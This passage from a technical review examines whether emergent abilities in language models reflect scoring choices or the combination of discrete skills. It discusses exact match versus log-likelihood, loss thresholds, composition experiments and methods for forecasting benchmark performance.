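Later research supports parts of the theory and disputes others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. The theory predicts this pattern, but a breakthrough on a group of examples needn't come from an indivisible skill. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to cases where parameters and unique data both limit how many quanta a model can learn. In the original theory, only the scarcer of the two sets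 the limit.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also treats skills as discrete but re-examines how quickly networks learn them. It finds that the quantization model accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, as it did in the parity experiment. An alternative called the Domino model, in which networks learn skills one after another, can predict equal exponents for size and steps. Both models wrongly predict that larger networks will do no better if a skill's frequency is exactly proportional to 1/k.

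According to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks probably learn many quanta gradually and in parallel instead of one at a time. Nam and colleagues' formula implies similar overlap for rare skills, because those with adjacent ranks have almost the same frequency. With α = 0.6 and a starting strength of 0.001, skills up to about rank 150 have passed 10% when skill 100 reaches 90%.

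Other studies give reasons to doubt that quanta are the right units. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the quanta researchers find in trained models often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise, and that the theory treats them as independent even though some skills build on others. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually built up internal features before suddenly mastering a whole task. An ability that appears all at once may therefore have parts that the model learned earlier.

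### Average loss and benchmark scores

The metric account assumes that loss falls smoothly, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite scaling laws as one reason to believe this. But the quantization model shows how the average loss could follow a power law even if the loss on every individual skill dropped suddenly. The metric account therefore needs evidence that loss falls smoothly on the particular task, not just on average. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to provide this evidence by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic.

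A benchmark score can rise gradually even when the underlying skills are discrete. Suppose each of 100 questions depends on a different quantum, and the quanta are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between rank 1,000 and rank 1,000,000. Every tenfold increase in model size then adds about 33 correct answers, and the score climbs steadily. If all 100 questions depend on the same quantum, the score jumps from chance to nearly perfect at one model size. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why some BIG-Bench tasks improve gradually and others suddenly.

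A shared quantum could also explain why many questions flip from wrong to right at the same model size, which the scoring rule can't. Three-digit sums are a plausible case because they all use the same procedure. MMLU is a less obvious case because a sudden rise would have to come from a skill that its many subjects all require, perhaps handling the multiple-choice format.

Michaud and colleagues think researchers could forecast an ability if they knew how often it helps to predict the training text. In their theory, a skill that is ten times rarer requires 10^(1/(α+1)) times as many parameters, or about 8.4 times as many when α = 0.083. But it is hard to measure the frequency of a skill that no existing model has.

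Tasks that need several quanta together could produce a jump in another way. Suppose a task needs the quanta ranked 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and each quantum takes up 100,000 parameters. A model with 100 million parameters has the first two but still can't do the task, and the ability appears only at a billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues thought this possible source of emergence deserved more study. In Michaud and colleagues' account of polygenic tokens, by contrast, each quantum helps separately and improvement is gradual. Nam and colleagues' model also can only add up the contributions of separate skills, so neither theory describes how a network learns to use several skills together.

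## Where the two accounts share a formula and where their predictions differ

When a task needs several skills, a model's chance of success is roughly the product of its success rates on each skill. When an answer has several tokens and is scored by exact match, the chance of success is also a product, in this case of the success rates on each token. The two accounts therefore use almost the same formula, and a curve that fits one will often fit the other.

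### Who does the multiplying

In the metric account, each factor in p^L is the probability that one output token is correct. The factors multiply because the scoring rule gives credit only when every token is correct, but a different rule could give credit for each correct token.

In the skill-combination account, each factor is the probability that a model applies one skill correctly. If an answer needs m skills and this probability is s for each, the model applies all of them correctly with probability s^m, assuming independence. Nayak and Varshney's γ^m has the same form. In this account, the product comes from the task or the model's computation. Suppose a multiple-choice question requires a model to resolve a pronoun, recall a date and compare it with another date. A model that gets only two of these steps right has no basis for choosing the correct letter, and no way of scoring its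 letter can give credit for those two steps.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) calculates how much exact-match scoring delays success when an answer has k separate fields, such as a name, a date and a place. If the error rate on each field falls with scale as a power law with exponent α, exact match reaches a given level at about k^(1/α) times the scale that a single field needs. With α = 0.5, three fields need nine times the scale. The paper calls this a "purely metric effect", which is correct for fields. But the algebra is the same if the three parts are skills, so a ninefold delay doesn't show whether the task required several correct fields or several skills.

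Both products can also apply to one answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) models a language model that writes out its reasoning. Its formula multiplies γ^m, the chance that all m skills belong to the giant component, by the chance that at least m reasoning steps succeed within a fixed budget. With five skills, γ = 0.94, and steps that succeed half the time, a budget of five steps gives a 2% chance of success, ten steps give 46%, and twenty give 73%. Further steps add almost nothing because they don't supply links that training failed to create, so the chance of success can't exceed γ⁵, which is also about 73%.

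### Three skills behind a single token

The two products behave differently under a continuous score. Suppose a question has four options, the answer is a single token, and the model needs three skills to find it. It applies each skill correctly with probability s and otherwise guesses, so

probability of the right answer = s³ + (1 − s³)/4

The table compares the three-skill question with a five-token answer in which each token is independently correct with probability p. The first column gives s for the three-skill question and p for the five-token answer.

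| s or p | Three skills: probability of the right answer | Three skills: loss | Five tokens: exact match | Five tokens: loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.00001 | 2.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.002 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 1.07 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

On the three-skill question, the loss falls by 0.07 at first, then by 0.24, 0.39 and 0.45. The curve has no break, but a researcher who tested only weak models would see almost no progress. The Brier score has the same shape, falling from 0.75 to 0.71, 0.57, 0.32 and 0.06. On the five-token answer, the loss falls fastest at the start, where exact match barely changes.

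A logarithm turns a product into a sum. The log of p⁵ is 5 log p, so any gain in per-token accuracy p raises the log score immediately. On the three-skill question, guessing adds a constant to the product before the logarithm is taken, which hides the early gains.

The losses depend heavily on the size of that constant. If the question were open-ended and a guess succeeded only once in a thousand tries, the losses would be about 6.2, 3.6, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.3, and the biggest drop would come first. A long flat stretch in the log-likelihood may therefore reflect the multiple-choice format more than how the model combines skills.

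These figures also assume that the model is equally unsure on every question. If it were instead certain of the answer on a share s³ of questions and guessed blindly on the rest, the average loss would be 1.38, 1.35, 1.21, 0.91 and 0.38, with most of the improvement coming even later. An open-ended format wouldn't reveal the early gains then either, because the average loss would depend directly on s³.

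Schaeffer and colleagues support the metric account by pointing out that reported jumps also occur outside multi-step tasks and are most common under multiple-choice accuracy. But a one-letter answer can depend on several skills, as it does here, so the answer format doesn't show how many steps a task has.

### Shapes, colours and sizes

Wei and colleagues suggested building an artificial task out of several sub-tasks, to see how each improves with scale and what happens when they combine. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment, but with image generators and over training time instead of model size.

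The researchers trained diffusion models, networks that turn random noise into a picture, on 5,000 images of simple shapes. A three-digit code specified whether to draw a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small. The training images covered only some of the eight combinations. To test the models on the rest, the researchers trained three classifiers to recognise shape, colour and size, and defined accuracy as the product of the probabilities that these classifiers gave to the requested properties.

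The network drew rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data, but its colours leaned towards red, the more common colour, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it began to draw blue versions of combinations that differed in one property from the nearest training example. Around the fortieth, it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles, which differed in two properties. A score that added the probabilities of getting shape, size and colour right, instead of multiplying them, rose smoothly.

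Okawa and colleagues conclude that abilities to combine concepts emerge suddenly because they depend on a product, and suggest that this partly explains emergence in large networks. They call the smooth additive score deceptive. But they chose to multiply the three probabilities, so their accuracy measure is a softer version of exact match, applied to properties instead of tokens. The same result could also support Schaeffer and colleagues' metric account, because switching to the additive score smooths the curve without changing the pictures.

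Multiplying the three probabilities may not be the main cause of the jump, because colour was the bottleneck and improved last. Once shape and size are almost always right, the product nearly equals the colour probability, so the late jump mostly follows colour. The additive score looks smoother partly because colour counts for only a third of it. The network had been drawing other new blue shapes for about twenty passes before it drew small blue triangles. Until then it couldn't apply blue to this combination, and a single number for competence at colour doesn't capture that.

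Combinations appeared in the same order when Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth property. The order held only partly on photographs of faces, where the properties were gender, smiling and hair colour. The researchers compare their networks to laboratory mice and warn against applying the findings directly to large models.

### Barak's argument that emergence can be both

Barak argues in *Emergent abilities and grokking* that an ability can depend on the metric and still be fundamental. He accepts that many abrupt jumps disappear under another metric. But a long piece of reasoning fails if any step does, which he compares to tossing k coins that must all land heads. With ten coins, raising the chance of heads from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the chance of ten heads from 35% to 90%. The task itself requires every step to be correct, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues chose the cutoffs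 in their vision experiments to produce a jump.

Barak also cites his own work on networks that learn parity. During training, their error and loss both drop abruptly, while the weights on the relevant inputs change more gradually. Rescoring the outputs with the loss doesn't reveal this gradual change inside the network, which weakens the assumption that a continuous score will always remove a jump. A purely philosophical dispute also becomes likely, because almost any abrupt change has some gradual process behind it.

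His argument is persuasive against the view that a jump isn't real if a smooth measure can be found. It doesn't establish that the jumps in Wei and colleagues' catalogue came from multiplying the success rates of separate steps. To establish that, researchers would have to measure the success rate on each step and check that the product predicts success on the whole task.

### When combining is a skill of its own

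The formula s^m assumes that a model with all the skills can combine them without making additional errors. Two-hop questions test this assumption. To give the birthday of someone's friend, a model has to recall who the friend is and then recall that person's birthday. If combining the two steps added no errors, a model that reliably recalled each fact separately would always answer correctly.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and answered two-hop questions well when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance at combining facts they had learned separately. Their loss also stayed near the chance level throughout training, so there was no gradual progress that exact-match scoring missed.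 *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) likewise found that two-hop success was usually very low even when the model got both single facts right.

A more realistic formula therefore needs another factor, c, for the chance that the model combines what it knows:

success ≈ s₁ · s₂ · c

If c rose quickly at some model size, a continuous score on the task would jump even though both component skills had improved smoothly. This is close to what the threshold skill-graph models predict. But c doesn't seem to be one general ability. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) found that success at combining known facts depends strongly on what links them, such as a country or a year.

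A larger model also doesn't necessarily have a higher c. In tests of LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) found that the first hop improved clearly with size but the second didn't. Newer models may behave differently.

One possible cause is insufficient depth. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with l sequential steps may need a network with at least on the order of l layers. A shallower model would fail however well it had learned the facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a model can encode both facts but process the second too late. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites other findings in which the model retrieves the linking fact correctly but its higher layers often don't use it.

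Unstable recall can look like a failure to combine facts. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts 70% of the time. After passing one check of both facts, it will recall both again only 49% of the time. It will therefore fail about half of those two-hop questions, even if it combines the facts correctly whenever it recalls them. *Composition Collapse* reduces this problem by checking both the facts and the matching sub-questions before it counts a failure.

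### Horizontal axes and missing model sizes

A product doesn't always make a curve steeper. Okawa and colleagues describe a simple model in which a network has a fixed chance of learning each of n skills at every training step and never forgets one. If that chance is 1%, the probability that the network has all n skills after t steps is

(1 − 0.99^t)^n

The table shows when this probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

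| Skills needed (n) | Steps to 10% | Steps to 50% | Steps to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 |

Okawa and colleagues say that learning becomes much sharper as the number of skills grows, but it looks sharper only on a logarithmic time axis. Training time multiplies by 22 during the climb from 10% to 90% with one skill, but by only 1.8 with a hundred. On an ordinary axis, the climb with a hundred skills starts later and is slightly slower, taking about 306 steps rather than 219.

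Under exact match, by contrast, a longer answer doesn't make the curve steeper, even on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, a longer answer makes the curve rise more gradually, as in the model of skills. So whether combining parts makes improvement look more sudden depends on the axis and on how the parts improve.

On a logarithmic axis, the exact-match curve is steeper when the loss falls faster. Stanford's lecture slides *Emergent abilities* (2026) give an example with an exponent of 10 that looks very discontinuous, with exact match rising from 10% to 90% when model size increases by just 36%. The same rise takes a 26-fold increase with 0.95, the exponent that fits GPT-3's largest addition scores, and an almost 9,000-fold increase with Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34. The formula is continuous even with an exponent of 10, but choosing that exponent means assuming that the loss falls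 abruptly.

Few model families have enough sizes to show the shape of such a climb. PaLM has three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so a climb that spans a 26-fold increase in size would include only one or two of them. Schaeffer and colleagues list testing too few large models as a cause of apparent jumps, along with the scoring method and small test sets.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto got around this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) by pooling 77 models from 21 families. Training compute isn't comparable across families, so they replaced it with a capability measure derived from standard benchmarks such as MMLU. Accuracy rose along smooth S-shaped curves as this measure increased on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' catalogue: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions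 in Persian. When fitted to weaker models, these curves also predicted stronger models' accuracy much better than curves based on training compute did.

Ruan and colleagues kept ordinary accuracy as the score, so rescoring can't explain the smooth curves. But plotting one ability against others may hide a jump, because abilities that all improved abruptly at the same model size would still give a gradual curve. The researchers reduced this risk for the two arithmetic tasks by leaving a set of mathematical word problems out of their capability measure. The result is good evidence that these abilities can be predicted from other abilities, but weaker evidence that they improve gradually with model size.

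Wei and colleagues also plotted MMLU scores against how well Gopher and Chinchilla models predicted Wikipedia text, and the curves looked much like those against compute. Compute and prediction quality happened to be closely related in these two model families, so the comparison couldn't separate the two.

### Predictions that could tell the accounts apart

Neither account predicts where most abilities will appear. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine that the metric account doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Both accounts do make predictions about other measurements, though these overlap more than the debate suggests.

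Varying answer length can distinguish the two accounts only if the number of skills stays the same. Longer sums need more carrying as well as more tokens, so both accounts predict that models will do worse on them. Comparing digits within one answer is more informative. If a model writes each digit of the answer to 556 + 497 as a separate token, the last digit requires only 6 + 7, while the tens digit requires 5 + 9 plus the carry. The skill-combination account predicts that the tens digit will improve later, although both digits are single tokens.

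Component skills can be hard to identify. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute supposedly emergent abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, researchers need to test both the skills a task requires and how well a model learns the task from its prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends checking easy and hard questions separately, because pooling them can create an apparent threshold.

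Variation across seeds also needs to be measured with a continuous score. Suppose one run gives each correct token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.90, and another run gives each a probability of 0.99. Their expected exact-match scores are 0.5% and 61%, which could look like a failed run and a successful one. If runs still form two clusters under a continuous score, the split is much harder to explain as an artifact of the metric.

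Researchers can test the skill-combination account directly by intervening on a network's internals. If a skill is real, disabling the part of the network that carries it should lower performance on every task that needs it, by roughly the amount calculated from the product. In the three-skill example with s = 0.9, halving one competence lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.52. The metric account doesn't specify which parts of a network produce an ability, so finding such a part would support the skill-combination account without refuting the metric one.

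| Measurement | Metric account | Skill-combination account | Do the predictions coincide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of a one-token answer | Improves smoothly with scale | Gradual versions: smooth, perhaps after a slow start. Threshold models: an abrupt change remains | Yes for gradual versions, no for threshold models |
| Answer length | Longer answers do worse under exact match, and per-token scores remove most of the effect | The number of skills matters, even for one-token answers | Yes when longer answers also need more skills |
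| Component skills measured separately | Improve smoothly under continuous scores | Improve before the combined task, which follows their product or waits for the ability to combine them | Both allow smooth components, but only the skill account predicts the order |
| Variation across seeds | One cluster of runs under a continuous score | Gradual versions: one cluster. Discrete skills or thresholds: possibly two | Yes for gradual versions, no if two clusters remain |
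| Interventions on internals | No specific prediction | Disabling a skill harms every task that needs it, while disabling the combining step leaves single skills intact | No direct conflict |

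## What continuous measures show in language models

According to the metric account, a jump should disappear when researchers replace an all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. Several groups have tried this on language models, and the result depends on which continuous score they use and on what the model has to know.

### Loss that improves while accuracy stays flat

Wei and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where the scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped with scale. Three tasks require a written answer (modified arithmetic, phonetic transliteration and unscrambling words), and the other three are multiple choice. Models with up to about 27 billion parameters scored close to chance on all six. The loss on the correct answers over this range shows whether the small models were making progress that the usual scores didn't capture.

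The loss fell on all six tasks, which Wei and colleagues say agrees with what BIG-Bench's developers had found. They concluded that small models improve in ways the usual scores don't show. They still called the tasks emergent, because the loss didn't explain why accuracy rose or show at what model size it would rise.

On the three written tasks, the loss also had an "elbow", a point where it began to fall faster, at about the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply. Only two LaMDA models, with 69 and 137 billion parameters, are clearly larger than that, so the exact shape of the elbow is uncertain.

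On the multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues also compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers. Among the smaller models, the average log-likelihoods of both rose together. The gap between them, which is also a continuous measure, appeared only at the model size where accuracy improved. One of the three tasks has only 32 questions, so its curve may be noisy.

Right and wrong answers can both become more likely, even though their probabilities have to add up to 1, because the smaller models gave more extreme probabilities. Suppose a model can't tell right from wrong answers on a set of two-option questions, but always gives one option 99% and the other 1%. If the right option gets 99% half the time, the model's average loss is 2.31. A model that gives every option 50% is no better at telling right from wrong, but its loss is 0.69. Loss can therefore fall because a model has become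 less overconfident, even if it has made no progress in telling right from wrong.

### Scores plotted against pre-training loss

Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang report the largest direct test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and nearly the same design. Three models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint saved about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

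Du and colleagues tested the models on twelve benchmarks, six in each language, and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. The points from different models fell on nearly the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner. When they plotted the scores against training compute, models of different sizes followed different curves on most tasks.

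On eight benchmarks, including trivia questions, reading comprehension and common-sense completion, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these, all three large models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Their scores then climbed gradually, so the curve has a bend but no vertical jump.

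The turning point remained on MMLU and C-Eval when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability stayed near 25% until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, although it is no less accurate than random guessing. Du and colleagues therefore count an improvement as progress on the task only once the score is below 0.75.

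Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored LaMDA with the Brier score and its jumps disappeared. They infer from the published plot that the scores were averaged over the answer options. Blind guessing would then score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, depending on the number of options, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. If they are right, the smooth curve mostly shows smaller models doing worse than guessing by a shrinking margin. They didn't re-analyse the outputs to confirm this.

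Du and colleagues make a similar objection to work by Xia and colleagues, who found that the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. The probability of wrong answers rose too, and the two began to diverge only near the end of training. Wei and colleagues had seen the same pattern across model sizes.

A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. If η is the loss at which an ability appears and L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on the same amount of text, the smallest model with the ability has

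N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters, where N₀ and α are constants from the scaling law. With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34, an ability that appears at half the distance from L∞ needs a model almost eight times as large.

The evidence for a threshold at 2.2 comes from only three training runs, because the 28 smaller models never rose above chance on the four benchmarks. The benchmarks are also not independent, since two of them are versions of GSM8K, one translated from the other. Du and colleagues found turning points on three BIG-Bench tasks as well, but with the same three models. Their results for Meta's LLaMA and for Pythia supported the link between loss and scores, but they couldn't test the threshold on these models because the necessary data were missing or the models were too weak.

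Still, it is striking that performance on an English exam, a Chinese exam and a set of word problems starts to improve at about the same loss. Liao and colleagues' theory predicts that abilities that draw on the same texts will appear together, and this may be an example. Another possibility is that the benchmarks all depend on some common skill, such as learning from the examples in a prompt. Du and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups of benchmarks to difficulty.

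### Whether the answer format explains the turning point

A model might be able to complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" but be unable to choose "C" when Canberra is the third of four options. If it learned the multiple-choice format at a particular loss, its MMLU score would start to rise at that loss even if its recall of facts had been improving all along. The continuous scores wouldn't show that earlier improvement, since they use the probabilities of the same options.

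The results on RACE, a reading test taken from school exams, count against this explanation. RACE is also multiple-choice, and Du and colleagues gave the models worked examples in a similar format, but scores rose from the beginning, so the format alone is not an obstacle for weak models. However, RACE supplies the article that contains the answer, so a model may be able to match options to the text before it can use letters in general. GSM8K has no answer options, and its scores start to rise at the same loss. But Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, which can produce a flat stretch in the scores even if the ability itself has no threshold.

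Fine-tuning can also test whether the format is the obstacle, because it gives a model a lot of practice with it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these on MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions and then tested them on a separate set. Fine-tuned models started to improve at a higher pre-training loss than models that had only seen examples in a prompt, but the curve still had a flat part followed by a rise. If the format were the only obstacle, that much practice should have removed the flat part. Some of the shift may still come from learning the format, since fine-tuning teaches format and content together.

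Snell and colleagues also report that emergence remains when they use a continuous probability score on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. This supports Du and colleagues' result because it comes from different models trained on different text.

A cleaner test of the format explanation would be to score the full text of each option instead of its letter. If the turning point then disappeared, the format would be the cause.

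The flat part may also have a slight slope. Suppose each question needs three skills, as in the previous section, and the model applies each one correctly 20% of the time. It would then get 25.6% of four-option questions right, compared with 25% from guessing. On 14,000 questions, chance alone moves the score by about 0.4 percentage points, so this model would be hard to distinguish from one that guesses. Du and colleagues' curves therefore show that progress is very slow above a loss of 2.2, but they don't prove that progress starts at that point. They are consistent with both a gradual skill-combination theory and a threshold theory.

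### Success rates too small for ordinary tests

Guessing hides weak performance on multiple-choice tests. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks where guessing almost never works and sampling many answers per question. The tiny success rates they found rose steadily with model size, which is consistent with the metric account.

Sampling also avoids a weakness of log-likelihood. Researchers usually compute the log-likelihood of one reference answer, but a programming problem has many correct solutions. Even a fixed answer such as "123" can be written as one token or as a separate token for each digit. The probability of the reference answer can therefore be much lower than the probability that the model succeeds.

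Hu and colleagues made their closest forecast, 5.987% against an actual 5.990%, by fitting a separate curve to each question. For questions that the small models almost never solved, they estimated success from the loss on the reference answer. They also fitted one curve to the average success rate. The table compares the two methods' forecasts for the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Training text | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
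|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (coding) | Code and general text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | Code and general text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Films from emoji | Code and general text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Fitting each question separately was better in three cases and worse in the fourth. The typical error is a few per cent or more, so the near-perfect forecast was partly luck. Averages are misleading here because easy questions dominate them. A small model may solve the easy questions fairly often while its progress on the hard ones is too small to affect the average.

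Five of the tasks that Hu and colleagues tested improved faster than the derivation from loss predicts, and they considered whether these tasks might need several reasoning steps. Suppose that the success rate on each step follows the derivation, with its own constants, and that the success rates multiply. On a plot of log(−log(success rate)) against the logarithm of model size, a single step gives a straight line. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of steps gives a curve along which improvement slows down, because the easy steps contribute most of the early gains and the hardest step determines the rate of improvement later. Multiplying steps can therefore make success start late, but it can't by itself explain why these five tasks sped up.

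They suggest instead that a network may contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can solve the same task, and that the best one determines its success. Suppose one circuit relies on memorised patterns and improves slowly, and another uses a general method and improves quickly. With made-up constants, their success rates might look like this:

| Relative model size | Memorised patterns | General method |
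|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0000002% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 0.64% | 61% |

A researcher who tested only models near size 1 would see the memorising circuit and forecast a success rate well below 1% at size 100. That forecast would be wrong by a factor of almost 100, even though each circuit improves smoothly. No practical number of samples from the smallest model would reveal the general method.

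A curve that assumes two circuits fitted the data from the five tasks better than a straight line, but it also has more adjustable constants. Hu and colleagues call their test of the two-circuit idea superficial. Researchers would have to find the circuits inside the network to confirm the idea.

### Probability on the wrong options

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores correlate much less with training compute once the calculation includes the wrong options. This happened in nearly every combination of benchmark, model family and statistical method they tested. In 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of correlation, the correlation with compute weakened or stayed the same at every step from log-likelihood to accuracy.

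An unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Australia is" shows how this happens. A small model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.1% and "Sydney" 0.2%, with most of the rest on words that aren't cities. A larger model that has learned that a city comes next might give Canberra 10% and Sydney 20%. The log-likelihood of the right answer has risen by 4.6, a large improvement, but the model still gives Sydney the higher probability. Whether an even larger model will complete the sentence correctly depends on which of the two probabilities grows faster.

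Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found this pattern in real benchmarks. The probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together as compute increased, but for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but don't know whether such trends would be regular enough to extrapolate.

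Their work narrows the original metric account, because only the probability of the correct answer, considered alone, improved predictably. Du and colleagues would add that we can tell whether the model knows the answer only by comparing that probability with those of the other options.

### Forecasting from models that still fail

Snell and colleagues took on a harder forecasting problem than Hu and colleagues did. They wanted to use only models that had not yet beaten chance to predict when a model would begin to do so. According to their paper, no method for this was known in 2024.

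They use fine-tuning to get a signal from such models. As on MMLU, models fine-tuned on GSM8K began to improve at a higher pre-training loss than prompted ones, and more fine-tuning examples moved the turning point further towards weak models. Snell and colleagues describe each curve as a flat line followed by a sloping one:

score = A · max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here B is the score at chance level, A is the slope and E is the loss at which the score begins to rise. They then model how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

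E = k · (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from fitting both formulas to many fine-tuned checkpoints at once. The forecast for prompting alone uses the number of examples in the prompt as D. This treats a prompt as a very small amount of fine-tuning, which is a bold assumption because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

The method located the turning point to within 0.1 of the true loss on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. In some cases it worked with models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the turning point. Loss changes slowly, so an error of 0.1 can correspond to a large difference in compute. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens would need about five times as much compute to lower its loss by 0.1. Snell and colleagues say that many of their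 errors were much smaller than 0.1. They also chose benchmarks on which larger models had already succeeded, so the method is less tested on abilities that no model has.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) takes a similar approach but gives the model hints instead of fine-tuning it. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without any. By fitting accuracy to both the amount of help and model size, the study could forecast unaided accuracy using only models that scored zero on the original benchmark. A standard forecast from only the same models' unaided scores was too high.

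The skill-combination account could naturally explain why hints might help. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.2% of the time. A hint that supplies three steps raises this to 9%, which a small test can measure. But the metric account could also explain this improvement if the hint supplied part of a long answer, so a smooth response to hints doesn't favour either account.

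Berti and colleagues describe a third method, by Zhang and colleagues, which forecasts an ability from small models' scores on simpler, correlated tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others, but still partly predictable.

### Downstream scaling since 2025

The early studies mostly tested whether a different metric would remove a jump in performance. More recent ones accept that the metric matters but disagree about whether anyone can reliably forecast "downstream" performance, meaning scores on particular tasks that come after pre-training.

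In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues (2025) re-examined results from two earlier projects. They found that scores usually followed no predictable trend, even when the training text and the text used to measure loss stayed the same. It was common for scores to fall and then rise, to show no trend, or to rise abruptly. A trend that held in one experimental set-up could fail in another. They limit their conclusion to current practice, because better measurement might reveal trends that researchers now miss and the two projects may share biases.

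The metric account predicts abrupt rises in benchmark scores. Scores that fall or fluctuate, like the dips Wei pointed to, are harder for its simplest version to explain, except on multiple-choice tests.

The findings also limit how widely Du and colleagues' loss threshold of 2.2 applies. Their models shared the same training text, tokenizer and design, and those with equal loss had nearly equal scores. Lourie and colleagues found that the relationship between loss and scores changes with the training text, the text used to measure loss and the task. Other models therefore won't necessarily gain the same abilities at a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues also warn that losses measured on different text are not directly comparable.

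*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic. It reports that a simple law can predict benchmark accuracy from training compute, without first predicting loss. Both studies can be right, because accuracy may follow a regular trend when a developer varies only compute, but not when other choices also change.

Predicting downstream performance still appears to be an open problem in 2026. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) accepts that the choice of metric can make emergence look better or worse, but says that extrapolating performance remains difficult even with carefully constructed metrics. It proposes training a neural network to forecast performance from more detailed information than loss or compute alone. A method like this might predict a jump without explaining it, so its success wouldn't settle the disagreement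 between the two accounts.

### What a smooth log-likelihood curve can show

If log-likelihood improves while accuracy stays at chance, something in the model is changing before the ability appears. This rules out the simplest idea of emergence, in which models learn nothing relevant until they reach a certain size, but it is much weaker evidence that the ability itself grows smoothly.

Researchers usually average over many questions, and abrupt improvements on individual questions can add up to a smooth average, as in Michaud and colleagues' theory. In the Pythia models, the loss on some individual tokens did drop at a single model size.

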